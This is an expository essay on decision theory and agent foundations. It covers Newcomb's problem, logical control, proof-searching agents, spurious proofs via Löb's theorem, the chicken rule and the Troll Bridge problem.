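# Logical control over a predictor's forecast: how an agent can tell whether a prediction depends on its choice

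## Predictions, choices and the meaning of control

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the payoff depends partly on facts the agent does not know. In one family of problems, the unknown fact is a forecast of the agent's choice. Before the agent chooses, a predictor examines it, forecasts what it will do and sets the payoffs accordingly. The agent's act cannot change the forecast, but the forecast may still depend on the agent's reasoning, because the predictor may have worked through the same reasoning in advance. This dependence is called logical control. An agent has logical control over a fact when the fact depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure (the computation that maps its situation to an act), although the act has no causal influence on the fact.

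Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about whether a rational agent should act on such a dependence. They mostly assume that the agent knows how good the predictor is and how it works, because this is given in the thought experiment. An agent that has to find this out for itself faces a harder problem.

### Two games against a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A highly reliable predictor, usually called Omega, has already forecast the choice. Omega put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing, and then it left.

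| | Omega forecast one-boxing | Omega forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The largest payoff, $1,001,000, goes to an agent that takes both boxes after Omega wrongly forecasts one-boxing, but a reliable Omega seldom makes that mistake. If the forecast is accurate, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,000, so the agent's best realistic outcome is an accurate forecast of one-boxing.

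In matching pennies against a predictor, the agent benefits when the forecast is wrong. Omega writes down its prediction, then the agent shows heads or tails. The agent gets 1 if its choice differs from the prediction and 0 if they match. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes a variant, with somewhat different payoffs, in which the opponent has enough computing power to simulate the agent's preferred move. The agent can then fool the opponent only when it experiments with another move, which is rare.

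Suppose the forecast depends perfectly on the agent's choice in both Newcomb's problem and matching pennies. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can use its control over the forecast to get the million by one-boxing. In matching pennies, it has just as much control but cannot use it to raise its score, because the forecast matches whichever side it chooses and it scores 0 either way. Control over a forecast therefore does not always give an agent control over its payoff. A matching-pennies player would rather not have this control, and would score 1/2 on average by tossing a coin that Omega could not foresee.

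### The arguments for two boxes and for one

The case for two-boxing rests on dominance. When the agent chooses, the opaque box is already full or empty. If it is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in each case, and the agent can see this without estimating Omega's accuracy.

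Dominance arguments do not always work. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study. Suppose she divides the possibilities into "will pass" and "will not pass", and in either case would rather have had the free time. Dominance then seems to favour not studying, which is absurd, because she is more likely to pass if she studies. Everyone agrees that the argument fails for the student, but people dispute whether the contents of the opaque box are related to the choice in a way that makes it fail in Newcomb's problem too. It does fail there if the possibilities must be probabilistically independent of the act, but not if they need only be causally independent of it.

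The case for one-boxing starts from probabilities. Let p be Omega's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast then expects:

- from one-boxing, p × $1,000,000
- from two-boxing, p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005. Omega only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the one in the clear box. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates the expected payoffs at 99% accuracy as $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

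This result depends partly on the assumption that p is the same for both kinds of agent. Let a be the probability that Omega forecast one-boxing if the agent one-boxes, and b the probability that Omega forecast one-boxing if the agent two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000a and two-boxing $1,000,000b + $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more only when a − b is more than 0.001. Suppose 99 people in 100 one-box and Omega forecasts one-boxing for everybody. Its forecasts are 99% correct, but a and b are both 1, so even by the evidential calculation the agent should take both boxes. High overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the forecast varies with the choice. An agent would also need to know how accurate Omega was for people who made the less common choice.

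Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that they split nearly evenly over what it was. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) report that Newcomb, with whom Benford had worked, would have taken only one box. They argue that the two camps are playing different games. Let y be the choice and g the forecast. In the first game, their joint probability is factored as P(g | y)P(y), where Omega sets how the forecast responds to the choice and the agent sets the choice. Maximising the expected payoff then leads to one-boxing. In the second, it is factored as P(y | g)P(g), where Omega sets the forecast and the agent picks a distribution over its choices that is the same whatever the forecast, so two-boxing is best.

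Wolpert and Benford prove that, in general, Omega's forecast cannot be both accurate and statistically independent of the agent's choice. If Omega is right with some probability above one half, whichever choice the agent makes, then independence is possible only when the agent is certain to make one particular choice. For example, if an agent two-boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the forecast, Omega cannot predict its choice perfectly.

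They offer this as a resolution of the paradox, which seems too strong. A defender of two-boxing can accept that choice and forecast are correlated and still hold that dominance needs only causal independence. The analysis does show that the story alone does not settle which of two mathematical structures the agent is in. Someone has to specify the structure, and an agent inside the problem would have to work out which one it faces.

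### Three theories of choice

Three decision theories deal with the gap in different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present all of them as ways of maximising the same quantity,

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(o if a) is the probability of that outcome on the supposition that the agent does a. The theories part ways over the word "if".

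Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes efficacious acts, which bring about good results, from auspicious acts, which merely indicate them. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist assigns a probability q that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 and uses the same q for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing is better for any q, as the dominance argument concludes.

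Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected payoff. It calculates each act's expected payoff using ordinary probabilities conditional on that act, so its adherents one-box whenever p is above 0.5005.

Followers of functional decision theory, a newer theory, choose the output of their decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure's output matters. Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes the aim as the best effects across all instances of one's algorithm. Levinstein and Soares defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). If Omega made its forecast by running or modelling the agent's procedure, the output matters both in Omega's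 model and at the boxes. A functional decision theorist imagines both changing together, and so one-boxes.

None of the theories helps the agent in matching pennies. Under evidential decision theory, heads and tails are each worth 1 − p. Functional decision theory also gives a tie if the forecast depends equally on either output. Causal decision theory has a further problem, because the agent's preference is unstable except at even odds. If the agent thinks Omega probably forecast heads, tails looks better. But once it notices that it is leaning towards tails, it has reason to think that Omega forecast tails, and now heads looks better.

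### Lesions and calculators

A forecast can go together with a choice for quite different reasons, and the theories come apart over which reasons should count.

The simplest way a prediction can depend on a choice is through causal influence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe who watches a calculator in Paris and writes down what it displays. A different display would have led her to write something different. If Omega filled the box only after the agent had chosen, it would be in the scribe's position, and nobody would argue about what to do. Newcomb's problem rules this out because Omega fills the box before the agent chooses.

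A choice and an outcome can also be correlated because they share a cause. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. The payoffs are almost the same as in Newcomb's problem, since a hidden background fact determines whether the agent gets the million and the agent chooses whether to take the thousand. A standard evidential decision theorist refrains from smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion and therefore of getting cancer. (Agents who follow some refined versions of the theory smoke, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.) Causal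 and functional decision theorists both smoke, because abstaining would not change whether they have the lesion.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a consistent agent must treat Omega and the lesion alike, either two-boxing and smoking or one-boxing and abstaining. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by imagining a causal decision theorist who is offered a binding commitment in each problem. She accepts a commitment to one-box that takes effect before Omega makes its forecast, because it will cause Omega to fill the box. She refuses a commitment not to smoke that takes effect before the cancer spreads, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without changing her chance of survival. So even a causal decision theorist treats the two problems differently if she is asked early enough.

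Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference lies in how the correlation comes about. The lesion contains no model of the agent's deliberation. Omega does contain one, so its forecast and the agent's choice are related much like the outputs of two calculators doing the same sum. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo, both will show 7336 unless something has gone wrong. Neither display influences the other. They agree because both machines compute the same function, which has one value for that input. The calculators can differ in design and need not share a history; one could have been built by distant aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, and they contrast it with a case in which both calculators happen to be pink, where the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one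 in Paris.

Errors weaken the relation but don't eliminate it. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in Tokyo, or Omega's model of the agent might be rough. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that an agent has complete "logical control" over its exact copies, and that this control should fall off sharply as the resemblance weakens. The survey doesn't specify how sharply, or by what measure.

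The calculator picture is persuasive when Omega runs the agent's procedure. It is less persuasive when Omega has only noticed what sort of person the agent is, and philosophers who reject logical control argue that such a predictor looks much more like the lesion. Another difficulty with the picture is that a procedure with a given input has only one possible output, so asking what would follow if it gave the other one is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory.

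### Controlling a constant

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online discussions from which functional decision theory grew, offers an account of how an agent can control an output that is already settled. In his view, A depends on B when assuming a further fact about B lets one infer something about A. If A depends on B, an agent that controls B also controls A, even though neither A nor B changes.

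In the calculator example, someone who has not done the sum knows only that both machines are adding the same two numbers. If they assume that the Paris calculator shows 7336, they can infer that the Tokyo calculator also shows 7336, and the same reasoning works for 7335. By Nesov's definition, Tokyo's result therefore depends on Paris's, even though the sum has only one answer.

Under this definition, the inference has to come from what A and B are. If any statistical association were enough, smoking would control the lesion. Dependence is also relative to what the reasoner has already worked out, so knowing more can remove it. Once the person has added the numbers herself, she learns nothing new about Tokyo by assuming that Paris shows 7336, and assuming that it shows 7335 contradicts what she knows about the machines.

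Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, applies the idea to Newcomb's problem written as a computer program, a model he adapts from Vladimir Slepnev. In outline it looks like this, with 1 standing for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    clear  = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + clear
```

The programs `world()`, `agent()` and `predictor()` take no input. Each is a constant program, meaning that its code alone fixes what it returns, much as the expression 6288 + 1048 fixes 7336. The call to `agent()` is not a setting that the agent can adjust, because one could replace the call with the agent's full code, and the program would then contain no such setting.

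Suppose that `predictor()` is a separate piece of software that computes the same output as `agent()` but resembles it in no other way. An agent that looks only for its own name in the code finds it only in the line about the clear box, and wrongly concludes that returning 2 rather than 1 adds $1,000 and does nothing else. This is the dominance argument again, here the result of reading the code too superficially. Nesov advises ignoring any dependence that the problem statement highlights and reconstructing all of the dependences from the definitions of the agent and the world.

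How does an agent control the output of such a program? It starts out not knowing what `world()` returns, even if it has the whole code, because it has not finished working out the consequences. Among the statements it cannot yet settle are some about itself, such as "`agent()` returns 1". These are peculiar in that the agent can normally not deduce them in advance but can make either of them true by choosing. Suppose the agent manages to establish this pair:

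- if `agent()` returns 1, `world()` returns 1,000,000
- if `agent()` returns 2, `world()` returns 1,000

The agent then has a reason to return 1, and when it does, `world()` returns 1,000,000. Searching for proofs of such pairs is one candidate test of control. Nesov calls the relation ambient control because the agent acts through every part of the world whose behaviour follows from facts about its decision, not only from its own location.

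Because the agent returns 1, the statement about returning 2 has a false condition. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then". The agent gets sensible guidance only because it does not yet know which condition is false. If it could prove beforehand that it would not return 2, it could also prove that returning 2 yields a billion dollars, or that it yields nothing. Nesov's account therefore works only if the agent does not know its own decision while it deliberates, and knows enough about the predictor to connect the forecast with that decision.

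Showing that a forecast does not depend on the choice is even harder. One inference from choice to forecast is enough to establish dependence, but an agent that has failed to find one cannot rule dependence out, because a longer search might succeed. For example, it might find a proof that two dissimilar programs always return the same value.

Functional decision theory does not remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that when an agent imagines a different output, it also imagines changes in all and only the things that depend on that output, but they set aside how it identifies those things. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls the lack of a method for detecting these dependencies from raw data the theory's biggest open problem. The person who writes down Newcomb's problem can stipulate that the forecast depends on the choice. The agent, as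 *Embedded Agency* points out, cannot see the problem from outside, and it cannot observe how its surroundings vary with what it does because it only ever does one thing in them. It has some knowledge of the predictor and of itself, and limited time to compute. What would it have to know or compute to tell that a forecast depends on its choice?

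## A predictor that proves what the agent will do

An agent can best check whether a forecast depends on its choice when the agent and the predictor are both computer programs that can read each other's source code. The agent then doesn't need a record of the predictor's past successes, because the question is a mathematical one about two programs, and the agent can look for a proof.

### An agent that searches for proofs

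Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a program that chooses in this way. His `agent()` can read its own code and the code of `world()`, the program that computes the payoff. It then does the following:

1. It lists all possible proofs up to a fixed maximum length and checks whether each one is valid.
2. It keeps every theorem of the form "if `agent()` returns A, `world()` returns U".
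3. When the search ends, it finds the theorem with the largest U and returns the A that goes with it.

A program can carry out this search because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols whose lines are each either an axiom or derived from earlier lines by a fixed rule. There are so many strings that the method is hopeless even for toy problems, and Slepnev agreed with a commenter that it was completely impractical. He wanted to show that a deterministic program could know itself perfectly and still weigh alternatives.

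In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, `world()` calls `agent()` both to make the forecast and to get the choice. The agent easily proves what each choice pays, and one-boxes. The proofs depend only on both calls giving the same answer, not on how `agent()` works.

The agent doesn't need proofs for Slepnev's program. It could replace every call to `agent()` with the number 1, run `world()`, do the same with the number 2, and compare the results. This doesn't work for Nesov's variant in *Controlling Constant Programs*, where the code that makes the forecast contains no call to replace. A proof search can still succeed there if there is a short enough proof that the predictor and the agent return the same number.

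The agent may not be able to rely on the theorems it finds, because one in each pair has a false condition. Soares and Fallenstein, two researchers at MIRI, argue that decision theory therefore needs an account of counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Proof search is one of two candidate accounts they discuss.

Slepnev defends the method by arguing that the agent cannot be wrong about the act it chooses. The agent picks the theorem with the largest payoff and then makes the theorem's condition true by acting on it. If its axioms are consistent, the agent must receive the payoff stated in the theorem.

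The theorem about the rejected act needs a different argument. Suppose the agent proved that two-boxing pays $1,000 and also that two-boxing pays $2,000. These can't both be right, so it could deduce that it does not two-box. Anything follows from a false condition, so it could then prove that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. It would then two-box, contradicting its own theorem. If the axioms are consistent and the search is long enough to include these extra steps, the agent therefore cannot prove both payoffs. Each act has at most one proved payoff.

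A commenter on Slepnev's post was puzzled that the agent, once it has proved both payoffs, cannot deduce that it will one-box, since one-boxing pays more, and then prove absurdities about two-boxing. To deduce this, the agent would have to show that the rest of the search will not find a theorem with an even larger payoff. It could do so if it could prove that its axioms are consistent, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. The agent could also learn its choice from a proof that recorded the whole search step by step, but such a proof would be too long for the search to reach. So the agent does not know its decision until it has made it, as Nesov's account of control requires.

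### Omega proves theorems too

In Slepnev's program, Omega makes its forecast by running the agent. In a more demanding model, Omega looks for a proof of what the agent will do. This model uses two standard mathematical theories.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a set of axioms about the whole numbers. They cover addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every whole number. Mathematicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so they can use PA to prove what a program returns, or that a certain proof exists.

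ZFC, short for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is a set of axioms about sets from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. It is stronger than PA because it proves a counterpart of every theorem of PA and also proves that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove about itself. PA is sound if everything it proves about the whole numbers is true.

Omega searches through PA proofs of any length. If it first finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, it fills the opaque box. If it first finds a proof that the agent two-boxes, or if neither proof exists, it leaves the box empty.

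The agent searches through ZFC proofs up to some length N. It makes up to four passes, looking first for a proof that one of its acts pays $1,001,000, then for a proof that one pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It acts on the first such proof it finds, and two-boxes if it finds none.

The agent therefore has stronger axioms than Omega, while Omega has more time. To connect its choice with the forecast, the agent needs the lemma that ZFC proves the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves the agent one-boxes.

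Half of the lemma is that if PA proves the agent one-boxes, then the agent one-boxes. This follows from the soundness of PA, which the agent needs ZFC to prove.

The other half is that if the agent one-boxes, PA proves it. The agent's search has a fixed limit, so the agent always stops. One could therefore write out every step of its run and turn this record into a PA proof that the agent one-boxes. The proof would be enormous, but Omega has no limit on proof length.

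The agent only has to prove that any program that stops has such a record, without writing the record out. The length of this proof grows roughly with the logarithm of N, so if N is large enough the lemma fits comfortably within the agent's limit.

The same reasoning shows that the agent two-boxes if and only if PA proves that it two-boxes. Since PA is sound, it can't prove both that the agent one-boxes and that it two-boxes. So if the agent one-boxes, Omega finds a proof of one-boxing and fills the box. If the agent two-boxes, Omega finds a proof of two-boxing and leaves the box empty. ZFC therefore proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000.

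We still need to check that the agent will act on the right proof. On its first pass, it looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, and it finds none if ZFC is consistent. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays this much, it would two-box at once, Omega would predict this, and the payoff would be $1,000. ZFC would then prove two different payoffs for the same act, which a consistent theory can't do. The agent can't find a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 either, because a one-boxer never gets the extra $1,000.

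On the second pass, the agent looks for a proof that an action pays $1,000,000. It can't find one for two-boxing, for the same reason as before, but it does find the proof for one-boxing, so it one-boxes. Its run can then be written out as a proof in PA that it one-boxes, so Omega has found such a proof and the box is full.

This is a very good test of logical control. The agent correctly works out from the code alone that the forecast depends on its choice, and it gets the million. But it needed to know that Omega's reasoning could be trusted. An agent limited to PA could not make this argument, because it could not rule out that PA is inconsistent and that Omega would find a proof of a false statement first. If Omega uses the stronger theory and the agent uses the weaker one, the agent two-boxes and finds the box empty.

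### The five-and-ten problem

Proof search can also go wrong when there is no predictor. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. *5 and 10* describes two ways the agent might reason its way to taking the $5.

In one, the agent reasons: "Suppose I take the $5. I always take the larger amount, so $5 must be more than $10. I should therefore take the $5." In the other, it reasons that it will never take the $5, since $10 is more. "I take the $5" is then false. Because anything follows from a false statement, the agent concludes that taking the $5 pays a fortune, and takes it.

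The second line of reasoning can't actually defeat Slepnev's agent. If the agent had proved that it would never take the $5, and then took it, its axioms would be inconsistent. The danger comes from a proof that makes itself true when the agent acts on it. Benja Fallenstein pointed out that such spurious proofs were a problem, and Slepnev built an example, which he posted under his forum name. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, separates the agent from the program that finds its proofs. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory.)

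In the example, act 1 pays 5 and act 2 pays 10. An adviser program hands the agent a proof. The agent checks it, and if it is a valid proof that one act pays a certain amount and the alternative pays no more, the agent takes that act. The adviser only ever looks for a proof of the following statement, X:

- if the agent takes act 1, the payoff is 5, and
- if the agent does not take act 1, the payoff is at most 5.

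If X has a proof, X is true, even though its second part looks false because act 2 pays 10. The adviser will find the proof and give it to the agent, which will check it and take act 1. The payoff will be 5, so the first part of X is true. The second part is also true, because its condition is false.

This only shows what would happen if there were a proof of X. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that there is one. It says that if a theory such as PA proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. The theory can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S" only for statements that it also proves. This is surprising, because one might expect a sound theory to prove it for every S.

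The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L constructed to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then the theory can prove both L and that L is provable, so it can prove S. We are given that if S is provable, S is true, so S is true. This shows that if L is provable, then S, which is equivalent to L. The theory has now proved L, so L is provable and S is true. Gödel's theorem about consistency is the special case in which S is "0 = 1", because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that the theory is consistent.

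In Slepnev's example, the theory can prove "if X is provable, then X", because the argument only requires reading the code. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. The adviser finds the proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

Every step here is valid, and X is true. But the claim that act 2 pays at most 5 is true only because the agent doesn't take act 2. The agent has treated that claim as information about what it would have got by taking act 2.

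The same trick works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the adviser looks for a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays at most $1,000. If there is such a proof, the agent two-boxes, Omega predicts this, and the payoff is $1,000, which makes both claims true. Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists. The agent therefore has a valid proof that it can't gain from one-boxing, even though the forecast depends perfectly on its choice and one-boxing would have paid $1,000,000.

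Switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't remove the problem. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. An adversarial source of probabilities could give 99% to "if the agent takes act 1, the payoff is 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes act 2, the payoff is 5". The agent would take act 2, and both statements would be true, so checking the source for high probabilities on false statements would not expose it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reports the same problem with agents that set their probabilities by a kind of betting market, where a trader who bets on what follows from an act loses nothing if the agent never takes it.

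One might object that Slepnev rigged his example. Nesov pointed out that an ordinary searcher would accept any proof about the payoffs, whereas this adviser ignores all the natural ones and accepts only X. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* similarly criticises an agent whose code searches for a proof of one particular statement and acts only if it finds one. Such an agent isn't trying to maximise anything, since it could only take the $5 or run forever. The post suggests that an ambiguity may be involved, because "the agent proves P" can mean that a proof of P exists in the agent's theory or that the agent's own search finds one.

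The objection is right about the two Newcomb models above. Their agents are not vulnerable, because they look for the largest payoff they can prove, and a genuine proof that $10 pays 10 beats any proof that $5 pays 5. Slepnev describes his earlier proof searchers as well-behaved by construction, but he also shows how someone might build a bad one by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays out 10 for act 2. The natural proof that act 2 is better becomes longer because it has to include this calculation. The spurious proof in favour of act 1 stays about the same length because it leaves the calculation out. If a programmer had made the searcher start with the acts that seemed likely to have short proofs, which sounds harmless, it might find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0, the same searcher could choose the right act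 because of the spurious proof, so its success would not be evidence that it works properly.

### The chicken rule

Spurious proofs depend on the agent's ability to prove that it won't do something. The chicken rule prevents this. Before the agent looks at any payoffs, it searches for proofs that it will not take a given act. If it finds one, it takes that act immediately. The rule is named after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each dares the other to swerve, because the agent is similarly prepared to defy any proof of what it won't do.

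If the axioms are consistent, the agent never has to carry out the threat. Suppose its search could reach a proof from the axioms that it would not take the $10. The agent would find the proof and take the $10. The axioms can prove what any program that stops will return, so they would also prove that the agent takes the $10, which is a contradiction. A consistent theory therefore contains no proof, within the range of the search, that the agent will reject any particular act. A comment under *Controlling Constant Programs* makes the same point, that no act is provably impossible unless something is wrong with the reasoning system.

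The chicken rule repairs the five-and-ten problem. It is easy to prove that taking the $10 pays 10. If the agent could also prove that taking the $10 pays at most 5, it could combine the two to prove that it does not take the $10. The chicken rule excludes that, so the second, spurious proof can't exist alongside the first. This protection depends on how far the agent searches. If the payoff calculation is very long, the proof that the $10 pays 10 may lie outside the agent's range, and so may the contradiction that would have ruled out the spurious proof.

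Other repairs seem to give up more. One commenter suggested building in a small chance that the agent changes its mind, so it can never be certain what it will do. Slepnev replied that if each copy of the agent has its own source of chance, the copies no longer vary together and the agent ends up with something like causal decision theory. If they all share one source, he said, the programmer has in effect told the agent where its copies are. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that an agent should treat reliably making a choice as equivalent to having committed to it beforehand. A commenter agreed that this works for the five-and-ten problem, but said it is basically causal decision theory again and might fail on the other problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve. An agent that protected itself from spurious proofs by considering only causal effects would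 two-box in Newcomb's problem.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has its own weakness, because it commits the agent to doing something for no good reason if the agent's axioms turn out to be inconsistent. Another party could make the payoff depend on that commitment. The decision theorist Abram Demski describes such a case in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. In the formal version, the agent reasons in PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

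| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| Agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

Mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, so the agent would be safe if it crossed. The agent searches for proofs about the payoffs, takes the act with the highest proved payoff, and stays where it is if it finds no proof.

Let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent will prove D. In Demski's first derivation, he uses Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and a commenter noticed that this step isn't valid in general. The argument works if one makes the assumptions in a different order, as Demski does in the later versions of the problem:

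1. Suppose PA proves D.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, it does so only if PA proves that crossing pays +10, or that crossing pays 0.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing. It therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
4. Since anything follows from a false condition, PA also proves that crossing pays +10. The agent crosses whenever there is such a proof. PA can verify both of these facts, so it proves that the agent crosses.
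5. PA has proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10, which is D. They relied on the supposition in step 1, so the result is that if PA proves D, then D is true.
7. This whole argument can take place inside PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

The agent finds the proof of D and an easy proof that staying put yields 0. If PA is consistent, it finds no proof that crossing yields more than −10, so it never crosses.

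Step 4 contains an implicit chicken rule. The agent's code has no separate instruction to do whatever it has proved it won't do, but taking the act with the highest proved payoff has the same effect. If the agent proved that it would not cross, it would also have a proof that crossing has the highest possible payoff, so it would cross.

A shorter argument works for the more abstract example in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, where act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 always pays 5. The agent takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 pays 10. Suppose it takes act 1. Then PA proves that act 1 pays 10. PA also proves that the agent takes act 1, since this follows from the existence of the first proof. So PA proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent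 theory can prove that. So if the agent takes act 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. PA can prove this too, and the agent takes act 2 and gets 5.

The agent acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that crossing is safe. Demski doesn't object to its staying off the bridge, but its reasoning bothers him. One would expect the agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

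If the test for logical control is a proof of "if I do A, the payoff is U", the test seems to give a false positive in Troll Bridge, whereas the spurious proof in Newcomb's problem led to a false negative. The agent in Troll Bridge has a valid proof connecting its choice to the consistency of PA, but it is hard to believe that its choice influences whether PA is consistent.

The successful agent in Newcomb's problem avoids this trap because it only needs to trust a predictor that uses weaker axioms than its own. If the agent at the bridge reasoned in ZFC and the explosion still depended only on whether PA is consistent, the agent could prove that PA is consistent, conclude that crossing yields +10, and cross safely. To stop it, the troll would have to make the explosion depend on the consistency of ZFC, which the agent can't prove by reasoning in ZFC.

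### Is the agent making a mistake?

Several commenters on Demski's post thought the agent was reasoning well. One summarized its argument this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, so the bridge will blow up. On this view, the agent has noticed that an agent with its code would cross only if something had gone badly wrong, and it isn't claiming any power over arithmetic. A person might similarly conclude that they would jump off a roof only if they had lost their mind.

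Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger and that bad players would bungle the checkmate, so she should avoid the move. This is a bad way to evaluate a move, because she should imagine making it to find out whether it is good, and she instead treats making it as evidence that she is incompetent.

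When the commenter pressed him on this, Demski conceded that if a player's skill varies from day to day, a move that looks foolish can be a sign that she is playing badly, and it may be sensible to expect more mistakes. He still objected to circular reasoning, where the move looks foolish only because bad moves will follow it, and bad moves will follow it only because it is foolish. He also accepted that the agent at the bridge might not be reasoning this way. It acts only on proof and can't prove that the bridge is safe, so it has some independent reason to think that only a broken version of itself would cross.

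That defence is weaker for an agent that can take risks. In Demski's second version of the problem, the agent assigns probabilities and maximises its expected payoff. It assigns probability zero to anything its axioms refute. If it assigns probability zero to crossing, it crosses, which is another form of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for this reason.

Suppose the agent's axioms prove that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule and not for the expected payoff, since it was certain that crossing pays −10 and staying pays 0. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, the axioms do prove that crossing pays −10, so the agent stays.

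The agent would refuse to cross however small the loss, even if the explosion took away only 0.000001 and a safe crossing gained it 10. An agent that was merely unsure of its own logic would cross at those stakes, but this one gives the safe crossing no weight because it has a proof that crossing leads to the explosion. I find this the most convincing evidence that something has gone wrong.

Commenters tried to restore the agent's uncertainty by limiting what it knows. An agent that hasn't yet found the proof might judge that crossing is probably safe, and cross. Demski answered that the proof is short, and that the agent's uncertainty disappears once it finds it. Another reader objected that Löb's theorem applies to PA as a whole, not to a search that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski conceded that this complicates the argument, but he believed it would still hold under some extra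 assumptions, based on Andrew Critch's work on a version of the theorem for bounded searches.

The result also drew the objection that it depends on arbitrary details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no proof. Demski replied that the troll can adapt. If the agent crosses by default, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever it does so. Demski expected a similar proof to work in that case, though he had not checked it in detail.

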